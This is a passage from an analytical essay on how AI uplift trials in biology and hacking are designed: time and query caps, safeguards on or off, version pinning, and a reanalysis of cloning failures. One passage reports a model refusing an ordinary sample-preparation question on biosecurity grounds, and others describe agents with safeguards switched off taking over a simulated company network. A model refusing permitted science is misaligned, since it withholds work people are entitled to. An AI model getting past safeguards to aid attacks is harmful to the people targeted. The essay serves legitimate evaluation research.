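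Giving participants more hours would have been a poor substitute for testing an agent. Some might have finished a harder chain with several more days, but the trial cannot show how many because almost everyone was still at zero when it ended. An attacker who waited a few months could hand the whole task to Claude Code. In this case, waiting may have helped more by providing a better tool than by allowing more hours of work.

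Measuring only completed attacks also gives little warning of such a change, because a fairly modest improvement at each step can turn a rare success into a routine one. In the eight-step example, 6% of attempts succeed when the chance of passing each step is 70%, 66% when it is 95%, and 92% when it is 99%. Counting the steps completed shows more of the intermediate progress, as it did in AISI's comparison of seven models. A null result on complete attacks is most reassuring when participants also fail early and newer models get no further.

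### Targets without defenders

Capture-the-flag challenges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Players know that a weakness exists and that someone has found a way to exploit it, so it makes sense to keep trying, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on a system with no usable weakness. Players also risk nothing if their activity is easy to detect. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying that its earlier simulated networks lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

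Even a small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. If each of 20 actions has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then ends the attack, only 36% of attacks get through, however skilled the attacker. AI could lower an attacker's odds by trying many things at random, or raise them by reducing the number of failed actions or finishing before anyone reacts.

AI can also help defenders, which tests of attacks alone do not measure. This is one reason Sperisen and colleagues recommend testing against people who can detect and respond to an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill, which would be another condition for researchers to report.

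For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, AISI built a harder target than before, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with stronger protections and no deliberate route in. It gave agents the goal of taking over the company's research systems, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

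The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. An eight-hour cap would therefore have turned at least half of each model's successes into failures. On RAND's challenges, the agent finished so quickly that the cap would not have mattered.

Zero Energy is still easier to attack than a well-defended company in some ways. Its computers have automatic protection, but it has no security team to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. It also differs from a typical target in ways that don't necessarily make it easier, since it is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, while most modern networks rely on cloud services.

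AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Between June and early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a new cyber trial comparing people with and without AI. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an October paper on attacking and repairing vulnerable software, defines "help" as what agents do by themselves, not an improvement in human performance. This may be a reasonable shortcut for tasks that an agent can complete alone, since the main remaining question is whether a novice can start the agent and leave it to work. It works less well for a long attack on a defended network, where a person may have to choose the target, notice that the agent has set off an alarm and decide whether to continue.

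## Query caps, amount of use and skill with the model

Someone using a chatbot has to think of each question, type it and read the answer, so time and habit limit how much help they get even when researchers set no query cap. An attacker can get around a formal cap by buying more access, but to get past their own limits they have to work longer, learn to use the model better or find a tool that sends the requests for them, such as an agent that can keep running while they sleep.

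### Formal and practical limits

Zhang and colleagues set one of the few query caps reported in published trials. Participants in the AI arm could make one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a long report. That allowed at most 13 requests in the 13-hour virology task, and only one or two for a question with a 90-minute limit. The cap probably made little difference, because participants did not use the tool in 62.5% of the AI arm's tasks. However, the researchers had advised them to use it judiciously, which may have discouraged some people from using it at all.

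Hong and colleagues report no query cap in the Active Site laboratory trial. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session, and roughly 850 each over the whole trial. Total use varied widely, from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the words and parts of words in which models process text), or about a million English words.

Without a cap, the number of prompts grows with the time available. At the same pace, someone who worked for 1,000 hours would send about 5,750 prompts. If people did better in a longer trial, researchers could not tell whether they benefited from the extra hours or from the extra answers.

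The number of prompts is also a poor measure of how much help a participant received. Aguirre and colleagues report that in RAND's hacking trial, half the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. About one AI user in five therefore used several prompts on a request that should have taken one. A cap of ten prompts would have limited these people much more than the others.

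The number of prompts is an even poorer measure of use with an agent, since one instruction can set off hundreds of calls to the model. When Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code on the same hacking challenges, it needed only simple instructions and minimal supervision, so a limit on the user's messages would hardly have slowed it down. To limit an agent's use, researchers would have to cap tokens, running time or spending.

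### Did heavier users succeed more often?

Hong and colleagues checked whether people who used the models more were more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only main task with enough successes for such an analysis. Each increase of one standard deviation in average tokens per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). The association was not statistically significant, and the researchers take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use brings more success.

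The interval is too wide to conclude much. In the AI arm, 69% of participants succeeded at cell culture. If that was the rate for an average user, the interval implies a rate between 61% and 86% for a user one standard deviation above average. Heavy use might have slightly lowered the success rate, or it might have raised it by more than access to AI did.

The main problem is that participants chose how much to use the models, and a larger sample would not fix this. Suppose that going from 10 to 30 prompts a day always adds ten percentage points to someone's chance of success. Able participants go from 80% to 90%, and those who struggle go from 50% to 60%. If the able participants send 10 prompts because they need less help, while those who struggle send 30, the light users will succeed 80% of the time and the heavy users 60%. More prompts would then seem to reduce success, even though they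 help everyone.

The bias could also run the other way. The token count covers all the tasks, and participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could start on virus production, so those who succeeded had more to ask about. Diligent people may also use more of every resource. Across both arms, people who searched YouTube more had somewhat better odds of success at cell culture (odds ratio 1.45, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.18), close to the figure for tokens. These associations are not enough to conclude that YouTube searches or token use caused the success.

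### A trial that could settle it

To measure the effect of more use, researchers would have to set limits on use at random. They could give everyone in the AI arm the same models but allow some people 5 prompts per session, others 20 and the rest as many as they liked. They would then compare the groups by assigned limit rather than actual use, because people who choose to use the models more may differ in other ways that affect their results.

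A budget can only reduce how much people use a model. A cap of 100 prompts a day would not have affected many participants at Active Site. To test the effect of heavier use than usual, researchers could give one group software that automatically sends each question ten times and displays all the answers. A tight budget may also change how people ask, since someone with five prompts left will probably write them more carefully. The trial would measure the budget's overall effect, including any such change, which is what a developer considering limits on its users needs to know.

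If a tighter budget lowered success at cell culture in a laboratory trial from 69% to 60%, researchers would need about 440 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, nearly six times as many as Active Site had in its AI arm. METR points out that most of that trial's costs were fixed and that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward, but comparing budgets with any precision would take hundreds of extra participants.

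A desk trial could test the effect of prompt limits more cheaply by assigning a limit to each question instead of each person. For example, the ten participants who answered most of Zhang and colleagues' questions could have had one prompt for some questions, five for others and fifty for the rest.

### When more answers help

Extra queries help mainly when the user can recognize a right answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.2, independently each time. The chance that ten answers include at least one right one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But a user who cannot tell which answers are right and picks one at random succeeds only 20% of the time, however many answers they collect.

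Most people fall between these two extremes. Suppose a user reads the answers one by one and acts on the first that seems right. They accept 80% of the right answers they see, but also some of the wrong ones. The table gives their chance of acting on a right answer, alongside both extremes.

| Answers available | Recognizes right answers perfectly | Accepts 5% of wrong answers | Accepts 30% of wrong answers | Picks at random |
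|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% | 31% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 71% | 40% | 20% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

With unlimited answers, the chance of success levels off at

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the chance that an answer is right, s is the share of right answers the user accepts and f is the share of wrong answers they accept. For the user who accepts 30% of wrong answers, this ceiling is 40%, and ten answers are enough to reach it. Removing a query cap would do almost nothing for this person. Someone with better judgement would gain much more, so a cap may hold back skilled attackers more than beginners.

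Novices do not seem to be good judges of whether an answer is right, since AI users in the trial by Zhang and colleagues were often certain of wrong answers. About half the people with AI expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. That is a sensible reaction when models disagree, but it doesn't help them decide which model to believe.

A user without any expertise could still pick the most common answer. If the model were right 20% of the time and its mistakes were all different, a user who took ten answers and chose the one that came up more than once, or a random one if none did, would be right about 65% of the time. This method fails if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If the wrong answer comes up 30% of the time and the right one 20%, the right answer will be the more common of the two in fewer than one in ten sets of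 100 answers, and asking more often would only make the user more confident in the wrong one.

### Correlated errors

The 89% figure also depends on the answers being independent, which they rarely are when someone repeats a question to the same model. Suppose the model can never answer half of all questions and gets the other half right 40% of the time. A single answer is still right 20% of the time on average, but ten answers include a right one only about 50% of the time. If the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, ten queries are no better than one.

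The hacking contest that Tang and colleagues studied suggests that correlated errors are a serious problem in practice. Less experienced players tended towards what the researchers call "answer shopping", or prompting repeatedly in the hope of a better answer. The strategy had a low success rate, even though a contest is ideal for it because the flag immediately shows whether an answer is right, and players need no expertise to judge it. Repeating a prompt doesn't supply an important fact that it left out, and the researchers found that novices' prompts were of low quality, while experts included more technical detail.

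A later query could get a different and better answer if the user adds new information, such as an error message, a photograph or a test result. The most useful later queries are therefore often ones the user could not have written at the start, because they depend on what happened after the earlier ones.

### Feedback from the laboratory

Someone who lacks the knowledge to recognize good advice can test it by experiment. If a procedure fails, the user can reject that advice and ask for something else. But experiments are slow. At Active Site, the median participant made only two attempts at each of the last three tasks. If each attempt had a 20% chance of using good advice and the experiment always revealed whether the advice was good, a user would succeed 36% of the time with two attempts and 89% of the time with ten. The number of experiments, rather than the number of prompts, would limit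 this user.

Experiments can also mislead beginners. If a correct procedure works only half the time in inexperienced hands, half of the correct answers will look wrong when tried once. Someone who tries each answer once would succeed 19% of the time with two attempts and 65% with ten. They might abandon the correct method and spend weeks on worse ones, which is one way more advice could slow them down.

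A query cap probably matters more in hacking than in laboratory work, because feedback in hacking is almost immediate. A novice in a laboratory may gain little from a thousand extra prompts in a week with time for only one more experiment. Over several months and dozens of experiments, the same novice would have more use for the prompts and more results to include in them.

### Models alone against novices with models

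In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices would have scored higher on many biology questions by copying the model's answer. The table compares the average scores of novices using AI with those of models working alone. For the first two sets, the model score appears to be that of the best model.

| Question set | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% |
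| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Handling human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

The gaps in the first two rows are striking because the models had only one prompt per question, with no examples or follow-ups, while the novices had up to 90 minutes, the internet and several models. Some novices may have chosen a weaker model, described the question badly or rejected a right answer. Part of the gap, though probably not most of it, comes from comparing novices with the highest-scoring model, which nobody could have identified beforehand.

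Novices did better than the models on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this might show the value of a long conversation, but the evidence is weak. The novices' score of 27.8% corresponds to five right answers out of only 18 questions. The best model's score falls well within the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 13% to 51%. A few participants also found the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for this set early.

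On desk tasks, the AI arm can therefore score well below what the same models make possible. An attacker needs little skill to paste in a question and accept the answer. If the model alone scores 49% and assisted novices score 25%, then 49% is the better estimate of what a user who trusted the right model could achieve on such questions. Researchers who report only the comparison with the control arm would miss this gap.

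Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred to models tended to score higher. Deferring helps when the model is more reliable than the user, which depends on the task. At Active Site, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave bad advice on cloning. A more trusting user would have done better at cell culture but no better, or worse, at cloning. Good elicitation therefore includes knowing which tasks the model is reliable on.

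Laboratory trials also cannot easily score the model alone, because a chatbot cannot handle cells. Researchers could use the chat logs to estimate the loss from poor elicitation. An experienced user could find where participants got stuck, ask the same model again with better prompts, and have biologists compare the advice without knowing who had asked for it. This would require a lot of reading but no new laboratory work. METR lists finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of logs among the problems that future trials have to solve.

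### What four hours of training can do

Asking better questions has an advantage over asking more questions, because it helps even a user who picks among the model's answers at random. If practice raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 40%, this user's success rate doubles. Asking twice at the old rate would produce at least one right answer only 36% of the time, and this user's success rate would stay at 20%.

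Trials have offered very different amounts of training. Participants in the contest that Tang and colleagues studied watched a two-minute video. Active Site's four-hour course covered prompting, working with documents and images, and dealing with false answers. It used general examples that did not reveal the study's tasks.

Hong and colleagues report that 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model diagnose problems with an experiment. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could not export files from Claude and counted only uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models. The course had taught participants about image tools, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the result. Some may have forgotten, found it inconvenient or had nothing useful to photograph.

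People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95 per standard deviation, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52), so it is unclear whether those who uploaded few missed much. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for tokens, since people may take photographs mainly when something has gone wrong. A trial could test whether uploading images helps by requiring a random half of the AI arm to upload a photograph at fixed points in each task.

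Practitioners interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues often saw participants use AI less than the researchers had expected. Some also saw participants rely on the chatbot and forget that they could search the internet. Most interviewees thought that a trial meant to measure a model's maximum effect should train its participants or recruit people who already know the tools.

### The case for months of practice

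There is some evidence that skill with AI can make up for a lack of subject expertise. Tang and colleagues found that players who knew little about hacking contests but had a lot of experience with AI achieved competitive scores, while players with intermediate hacking knowledge but little AI experience solved few challenges. The study had only 41 participants, though, and it measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI. People who had solved many may be talented or persistent as well as good at prompting.

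Results from Hack The Box's contest between human teams and teams with AI are also consistent with an effect of skill. SecurityBrief UK, a technology news site, reports that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, and that the company attributed this partly to limited fluency with the tools. Hack The Box sells training, so it has an interest in this explanation. Some weak teams still solved more challenges with AI.

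General experience with chatbots had no clear benefit in the Active Site trial. Within the AI arm, each additional standard deviation of self-reported experience was associated with 0.78 times the odds of success at cell culture (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.31). Experience with tasks such as writing essays may not help much with cell culture. However, the interval is also compatible with a moderate benefit, and self-reports are a rough measure of skill.

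No published biology or cyber uplift trial seems to have measured how skill with a model grows over several months. Active Site's eight-week trial offers only a discouraging hint, since people in the AI arm became less convinced that the models were helping them. They may have been learning the models' real limits, which is a useful skill, and their tasks were also getting harder, so the trial cannot show whether they were becoming better users.

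To measure the effect of practice, researchers would need four groups. They could give a random half of their novices three months of paid practice with AI on unrelated problems, then randomly assign the people in each half to do the real task with or without AI. If practice raised success only among people with AI, it would have improved their ability to get useful answers from the model. If it raised success equally with and without AI, people would have learned something more general, such as how to approach a hard problem. The models would have to stay the same throughout, because researchers could otherwise mistake the effect of a better model for an improvement in users' skill.

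An attacker might not need practice with the model if someone else has built a tool that does the skilled part. METR notes that outside developers can take months to build tools and techniques that make a new model more useful, so a trial held around the model's release would miss them. In hacking, Claude Code already spares its user most of the prompting. In biology, Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a specialized system that makes fewer errors when analysing DNA sequences. Such errors were one of the main weaknesses of the chatbots in their trial.

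Such tools would have to be usable at a laboratory bench, unlike the talking chatbot that distracted participants at Los Alamos. But one skilled developer can build a tool, and everyone who gets a copy benefits from that person's practice. Trials of untrained novices with ordinary chatbots could therefore go out of date even if the models and the novices stay the same.

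## Which models participants are given

Developers release new models every few months and adjust the safeguards on existing ones. Researchers planning a trial have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on, whether to offer one model or several, and whether participants may switch if a better model comes out during the trial. The right choices depend on what the researchers want to know. A developer may want to measure the most its model could help an attacker, which matters if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model. A government may care more about how much help people can get from the products on sale today.

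### Safeguards on or off

The main trials have handled safeguards very differently.

| Trial | Models offered | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND, biology) | One chatbot per team | On; some teams said refusals slowed them down |
| OpenAI (biology) | GPT-4 | Off for the biologists, who had a research-only version |
| Anthropic (biology) | One Claude model per group | Removed |
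| Zhang and colleagues (biology) | Many, from several companies | On; 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty |
| Hong and colleagues (laboratory) | Any from three companies | Safety classifiers off |
| Aguirre and colleagues (RAND, hacking) | Five, from three companies | On; half the AI users had a request refused |

Leaving the safeguards on usually lowers the measured uplift, because some requests go unanswered and others take several attempts. The effect is larger when the time cap is short. An hour lost to refusals is 12.5% of an eight-hour hacking trial, but less than 1% of the 156 hours that participants had at Active Site.

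The figures on refusals are hard to compare because the studies measured different things. In RAND's hacking trial, 40% of the people who had a request refused needed three or more follow-ups. In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly nine in ten people reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, but someone who is refused once and then gets an answer may still report little difficulty. Novices' reports are also unreliable because they may not notice when a cautious model has left something out. Scale AI says refusals had little apparent effect in the study, but measuring that effect would have required a group using the same models without safeguards.

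Safeguards may also have distorted a comparison within OpenAI's trial. GPT-4 raised accuracy more among the biologists than among the students, but only the biologists had the version that did not refuse. The biologists may have gained more because experts benefit more from a model, or because their model answered more questions. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference may also be due to chance.

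A model whose safeguards are described as "off" may still refuse dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues did without classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, but a model can also be trained to refuse. This probably mattered little at Active Site, where participants worked with harmless materials and made few requests that the models were likely to refuse.

Harmless tasks, however, make it hard to learn about safeguards. A model may help with a harmless stand-in but refuse the dangerous task it represents, in which case a trial with the safeguards on would overstate what an attacker could get from the public product. A trial can also understate what an attacker could get, because safeguards sometimes block ordinary science. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked models a question about preparing patient samples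 for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered. A molecular biologist gave two of the open-weight answers 85% and the Opus 5 answer 75%. One question and one judge are too few to rank the models, but a trial that offered only Opus 5.5 would have found no uplift on this question, even though an attacker could have got a good answer from another model.

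Researchers could measure both a model's capability and the effect of its safeguards by randomly assigning people in the AI arm to use the model with or without safeguards. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI, 30% with the unrestricted model and 18% with the safeguarded one. The model's uplift is then 20 percentage points without safeguards and 8 with them, so the safeguards remove 60% of the uplift. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 18%, a trial would need about 195 people in each AI group, which is more than any published laboratory trial has had in total.

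If a trial can include only one AI group, giving that group a model with its safeguards off seems better. People who gain nothing from an unrestricted model are unlikely to gain much from a restricted one, so a precise null result would apply to both. A null result with the safeguards on doesn't show whether the model would help someone who got past them.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society for STREAM. They wrote its criteria for benchmarks and gave only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, in an appendix, but the criteria about the model suit a trial just as well. Under those criteria, a developer should name the exact version or versions it tested and list the safeguards active during the test, along with any changes it made to its elicitation because of those safeguards.

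The rule on safeguards exists because developers can make a model look safer than it is by publishing results only for the protected version. If users later find a way past the protection, those results no longer describe what the model will do. Readers also need these details to tell whether a low score came from a weak model or from a capable one that refused or that the testers used badly.

McCaslin and colleagues also point out that developers often cannot reverse the release of an open-weight model. Because users can also remove such a model's safeguards, results from the protected version are especially uninformative. If some details of a test are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in its own report.

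### One model or several

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how much it would help an attacker, and a trial with only that model addresses this directly. But attackers can use all the models on the market. Zhang and colleagues argue that single-model trials miss much of what people do with AI, such as using a second model to check facts or test reasoning, or combining models to get more than any one would provide.

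Giving participants several models should usually raise their success rate, partly because another model may help when one refuses or lacks the knowledge. But it can lower the success rate of participants who cannot judge the answers. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and another 50%, and their errors are independent. At least one is right 80% of the time, but a user who asks both and picks an answer at random is right only 55% of the time, which is worse than always trusting the better model. To benefit from having both, the user must choose correctly more than 60% of the time when only one is right.

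Offering several models also makes it impossible to tell which one helped. Hong and colleagues let the AI arm use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including several at once. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to all three companies' models, not each company's share. To separate the models' effects, researchers would have to assign them at random. Comparing participants by the model they preferred would not work, because better participants may prefer different models, or people may switch when they get stuck.

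Because other models are already available, researchers must also decide whether the control arm can use them. Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, 25% with existing models and 30% once a new model comes out. AI as a whole adds 20 percentage points, and releasing the new model adds 5. Both figures are correct, and a developer deciding on a release can reasonably ask for the smaller one. But if every developer reported only the increase over its competitors' models, four successive releases could each add 5 points and look minor, even though together they raised the success rate from 10% to 30%.

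With a control arm that has only internet access, researchers can measure the total uplift a new model gives over the internet alone. Adding a group that uses existing models would also let them measure how much the new model adds beyond those models, but would require more participants.

### Models that arrive during the trial

Participants at Active Site could use any model from the three companies, so they gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out in August 2025. At most 16 of the 39 sessions took place that month. Judging by the dates, about half the AI arm had already succeeded at cell culture by the end of July, so the new models came too late to help them with it. Participants still working on cloning and virus production could have benefited more.

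Late additions like these change what the AI arm's result describes, but the comparison between the arms is still fair because participants were assigned at random. In the earlier example, where people work at a constant speed, 40% of the control arm could eventually succeed, and 31.6% would do so within 156 hours. Suppose the original models make people 1.2 times as fast, and new models available for the last 50 hours make them three times as fast.

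| Models used by the AI arm | Success rate at 156 hours | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original models throughout | 33.8% | 2 points |
| New models for the last 50 hours | 37.5% | 6 points |
| New models throughout | 39.6% | 8 points |

A trial that reported 6 points would overstate the original models' effect and understate the new ones'. If only one person in nine switched, the difference would be less than 3 points, and the new models would seem to add almost nothing. The time-to-success curve would also be harder to interpret. If it rose more steeply near the end, researchers could not tell whether people had become better at the work, learned to use AI or been given a better model.

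It is realistic to assume that one in nine participants will switch to a model released during a trial. When Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through their data collection, Zhang and colleagues made it available to imitate real-world conditions, and 11% of participants used it. They found no significant effect on the results, but in a study of 57 people that means about six users, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Participants answering the shorter questions always took the next one from whichever set had the fewest completed tasks, so a change of models partway through was unlikely to affect one set much more than the others.

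A model's behavior can change even when its name doesn't. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of how models from ten developers respond to 542 biology prompts, which range from harmless to extremely dangerous. Most models' results barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57% within a few days. If a trial had been running at the time, participants who did most of their work in November would have had a noticeably more helpful chatbot than those who did most of theirs in October, and the researchers might never have known.

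### The case for fixing the version

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model updates during a study among the threats to internal validity, which is the confidence that the treatment caused the difference between the arms. It recommends pinning the version, so that participants use the same specified model throughout the study. Medical trials usually follow the same logic, in that researchers don't change the drug partway through.

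Pinning also makes the work easier for others to repeat. Nobody outside the company can inspect a closed model, so later researchers depend on the prompts, the logs and an accurate record of the version. According to the guidelines, trial reports often leave out these details. Under CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, two standards for medical trials of AI, researchers should report the version and plan for updates, but both standards assume a treatment that mostly stays the same.

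A pinned model version may still behave differently over the course of a trial. Developers can change the filter that screens requests without changing the model, so researchers who leave safeguards on also need to check whether the safeguards have changed. Sending the same set of harmless prompts every day would catch a shift like the one SecureBio observed.

### The case for updating

The argument for giving participants new models as they are released is that it improves external validity, or how well a result carries over to other people, tasks and settings. An attacker who works for six months will switch to newer models during that time, so a long trial that keeps participants on one version becomes less realistic as it goes on. The guidelines acknowledge that findings for one version may not hold for another.

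Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners who face this conflict when they run uplift trials, some of them commercially. According to the guidelines' summary of the interviews, the usual methods for establishing cause and effect fit poorly with models that change quickly, users whose habits and skills keep shifting, and easy access to other AI. Signature Science (2026), a company that designs laboratory uplift tests, reports that its head of AI biosafety was among the interviewees.

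A less obvious drawback of updating is that the result would depend on when new models happened to be released during the trial. If two strong models came out in the first month, the AI arm would do better than if they came out in the last. The next six months would bring a different sequence of releases, so researchers would learn a lot about the half-year they studied but little they could apply to another.

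When a new model comes out, researchers could settle much of this by giving it to a random half of the AI arm and keeping the other half on the old version. Results from the half with the old version would show the effect of a fixed model over time, and the difference between the halves would show how much a patient attacker gains from upgrading. Splitting the arm would reduce statistical power. In a trial the size of Active Site's, each half would have fewer than 40 people, so the design would work better in cheaper desk trials or in the continuous trial that METR has proposed.

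METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a similarly designed pilot outside biology and hacking. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that gives a model extra training, and the researchers randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone worked on the same task, the pilot isolates the effect of changing the model, which a comparison of two trials from different years cannot do. It does not measure how much either model helps compared with having no AI, since all participants had access to one.

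### Why cloning failed at Active Site

Repeating a laboratory trial with every new model would take far too long. Researchers can instead search an old trial's records for bad advice from the models and ask newer models the same questions. Rodriguez and colleagues published such an analysis of the Active Site trial in November 2026. They used the study's records to reconstruct what each participant had done, read the participants' conversations with the models, and focused on cloning, where the AI arm had done slightly worse than the control arm.

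Before starting laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. This requires only reading and comparing sequences, so a chatbot should be able to help if the user supplies enough information. A mistake at this stage makes the later steps fail, however skilled the participant is at lab work.

Of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested any materials, Hong and colleagues counted 56 as having requested the correct ones, but only 12 of them finished. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were correct. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that many people had then used the wrong ones. Inexperience with lab work may therefore not have been the main reason so few finished.

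They therefore counted people again, this time by the design each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage | People in the AI arm |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people, 31 were following a design that could not have worked. Among the 29 with a workable design, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56 who had seemed to be on the right track. Because the group of 29 is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the 41% is wide, from about 26% to 59%.

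Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper estimate, because the people with a bad design may have been less careful in general and might have failed at the laboratory work even with a good one. Using last attempts probably raises the figure too. People who succeeded had no reason to try again, so their last attempt always used a workable design. Someone who started with the right design, made a mistake in the laboratory and then switched to a wrong design would count as a design failure, although the mistake caused the first failure and perhaps the switch.

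The table also covers only the AI arm. In the control arm, 14 of 76 people completed the task without any model, so at least 14 found a workable design by themselves. Bad advice can explain why AI users failed, but whether it explains the lack of uplift depends on how often people without AI made the same mistakes.

Even with these reservations, the reanalysis weakens the idea that a lack of hands-on skill kept AI from helping. Some observers had drawn that conclusion from the original trial, while others thought the mid-2025 models weren't good enough. For cloning, the notebooks give considerable support to the view that the models were too weak. Skill still mattered, since more than half of the people with a workable design failed.

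### How newer models handle the same decisions

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. A 2026 model recommended the right DNA and method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. The newer models were also much less sensitive to badly written prompts.

For novices, a model's improved handling of poor prompts may matter more than its improved knowledge. A beginner may use the wrong term or leave out a sequence or the list of available materials. If a model gives good advice only in response to expert prompts, beginners can't use most of its ability. A model that fills in missing details or prompts the user for them reduces the need for the months of practice that trials leave out.

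Newer models still cannot reliably plan cloning experiments, however. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tests whether models can plan these experiments from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra did best but passed only 27% of the tasks that required developing a protocol. Even with ten attempts at each, it failed to solve 14 of 50. If every attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, only about two tasks would have remained unsolved, so the failures were concentrated in tasks that were consistently difficult for the model.

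The two findings are compatible because picking the right pieces from a short list is one decision, while a complete protocol requires many. A model that gets each of eight independent decisions right 85% of the time will get all eight right 27% of the time. The benchmark's results also suggest that the models were often close. Their failures rarely came from a lack of basic knowledge and were typically errors that an experienced molecular biologist would catch in a routine check. Novices are least able to make that check, so a near miss may set them back as much as a badly wrong answer.

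### What replaying old prompts can and cannot show

One advantage of replaying prompts from an old trial is that they come from novices, whose omissions and misunderstandings an expert would find hard to imitate. Because the wording stays the same, a difference between the answers must come from the models or from chance. Researchers can also repeat the exercise within days of a new model's release, without recruiting participants or opening a laboratory.

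Chance alone can make a new model look much better than an old one if researchers replay only the conversations in which the old model gave bad advice. Suppose the old model gave good advice on a certain question half the time, at random. Replayed on only its failures, the same model would now be right half the time, an apparent improvement from 0% to 50%. To avoid this, researchers should run the old model again alongside the new one, several times for each prompt, and include the prompts it originally answered well. They can do this only if the developer still offers the old version, which is another reason to record exactly which version participants used.

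A replay is also most reliable for the first reply, because each later message from the user depends on what the old model wrote. If the old model recommended the wrong method and the user asked how to carry it out, that question makes little sense when put to a new model that would have recommended something else. Researchers can test whether the new model points out the mistake, but they can't recover the conversation the user would have had with it.

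Old records also can't show what people would have done with better advice. Some might have ignored it, or preferred a wrong answer from another model. Seventeen people in the AI arm never requested any materials for cloning, and better answers would not have helped them with questions they never asked. Anyone who got a correct design would still have had to carry it out.

A small desk trial could fill part of this gap. Researchers could give new novices the same goal and list of materials, and randomly assign them to use a 2025 model, a 2026 model or only the internet. Participants would have an afternoon to choose a design, which researchers could grade immediately. If people with the newer model chose workable designs far more often, the improvement seen in the replay would hold for real users. The internet-only group would also provide the missing comparison with people who have no AI.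 Only the bench work, which requires a laboratory, would remain untested.

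## How much time and access real attackers have

Documented attackers only partly match the one critics of short trials usually have in mind, who works for months with unlimited help from AI. The best-known terrorist biological weapons programme lasted for years but lost much of that time to interruptions. Some recorded hacking operations that used AI reached their goal in less than the eight hours that RAND gave its participants.

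### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the programme's history from interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, and Bleek summarizes the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult had thousands of members and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, but the programme worked mainly with bacteria.

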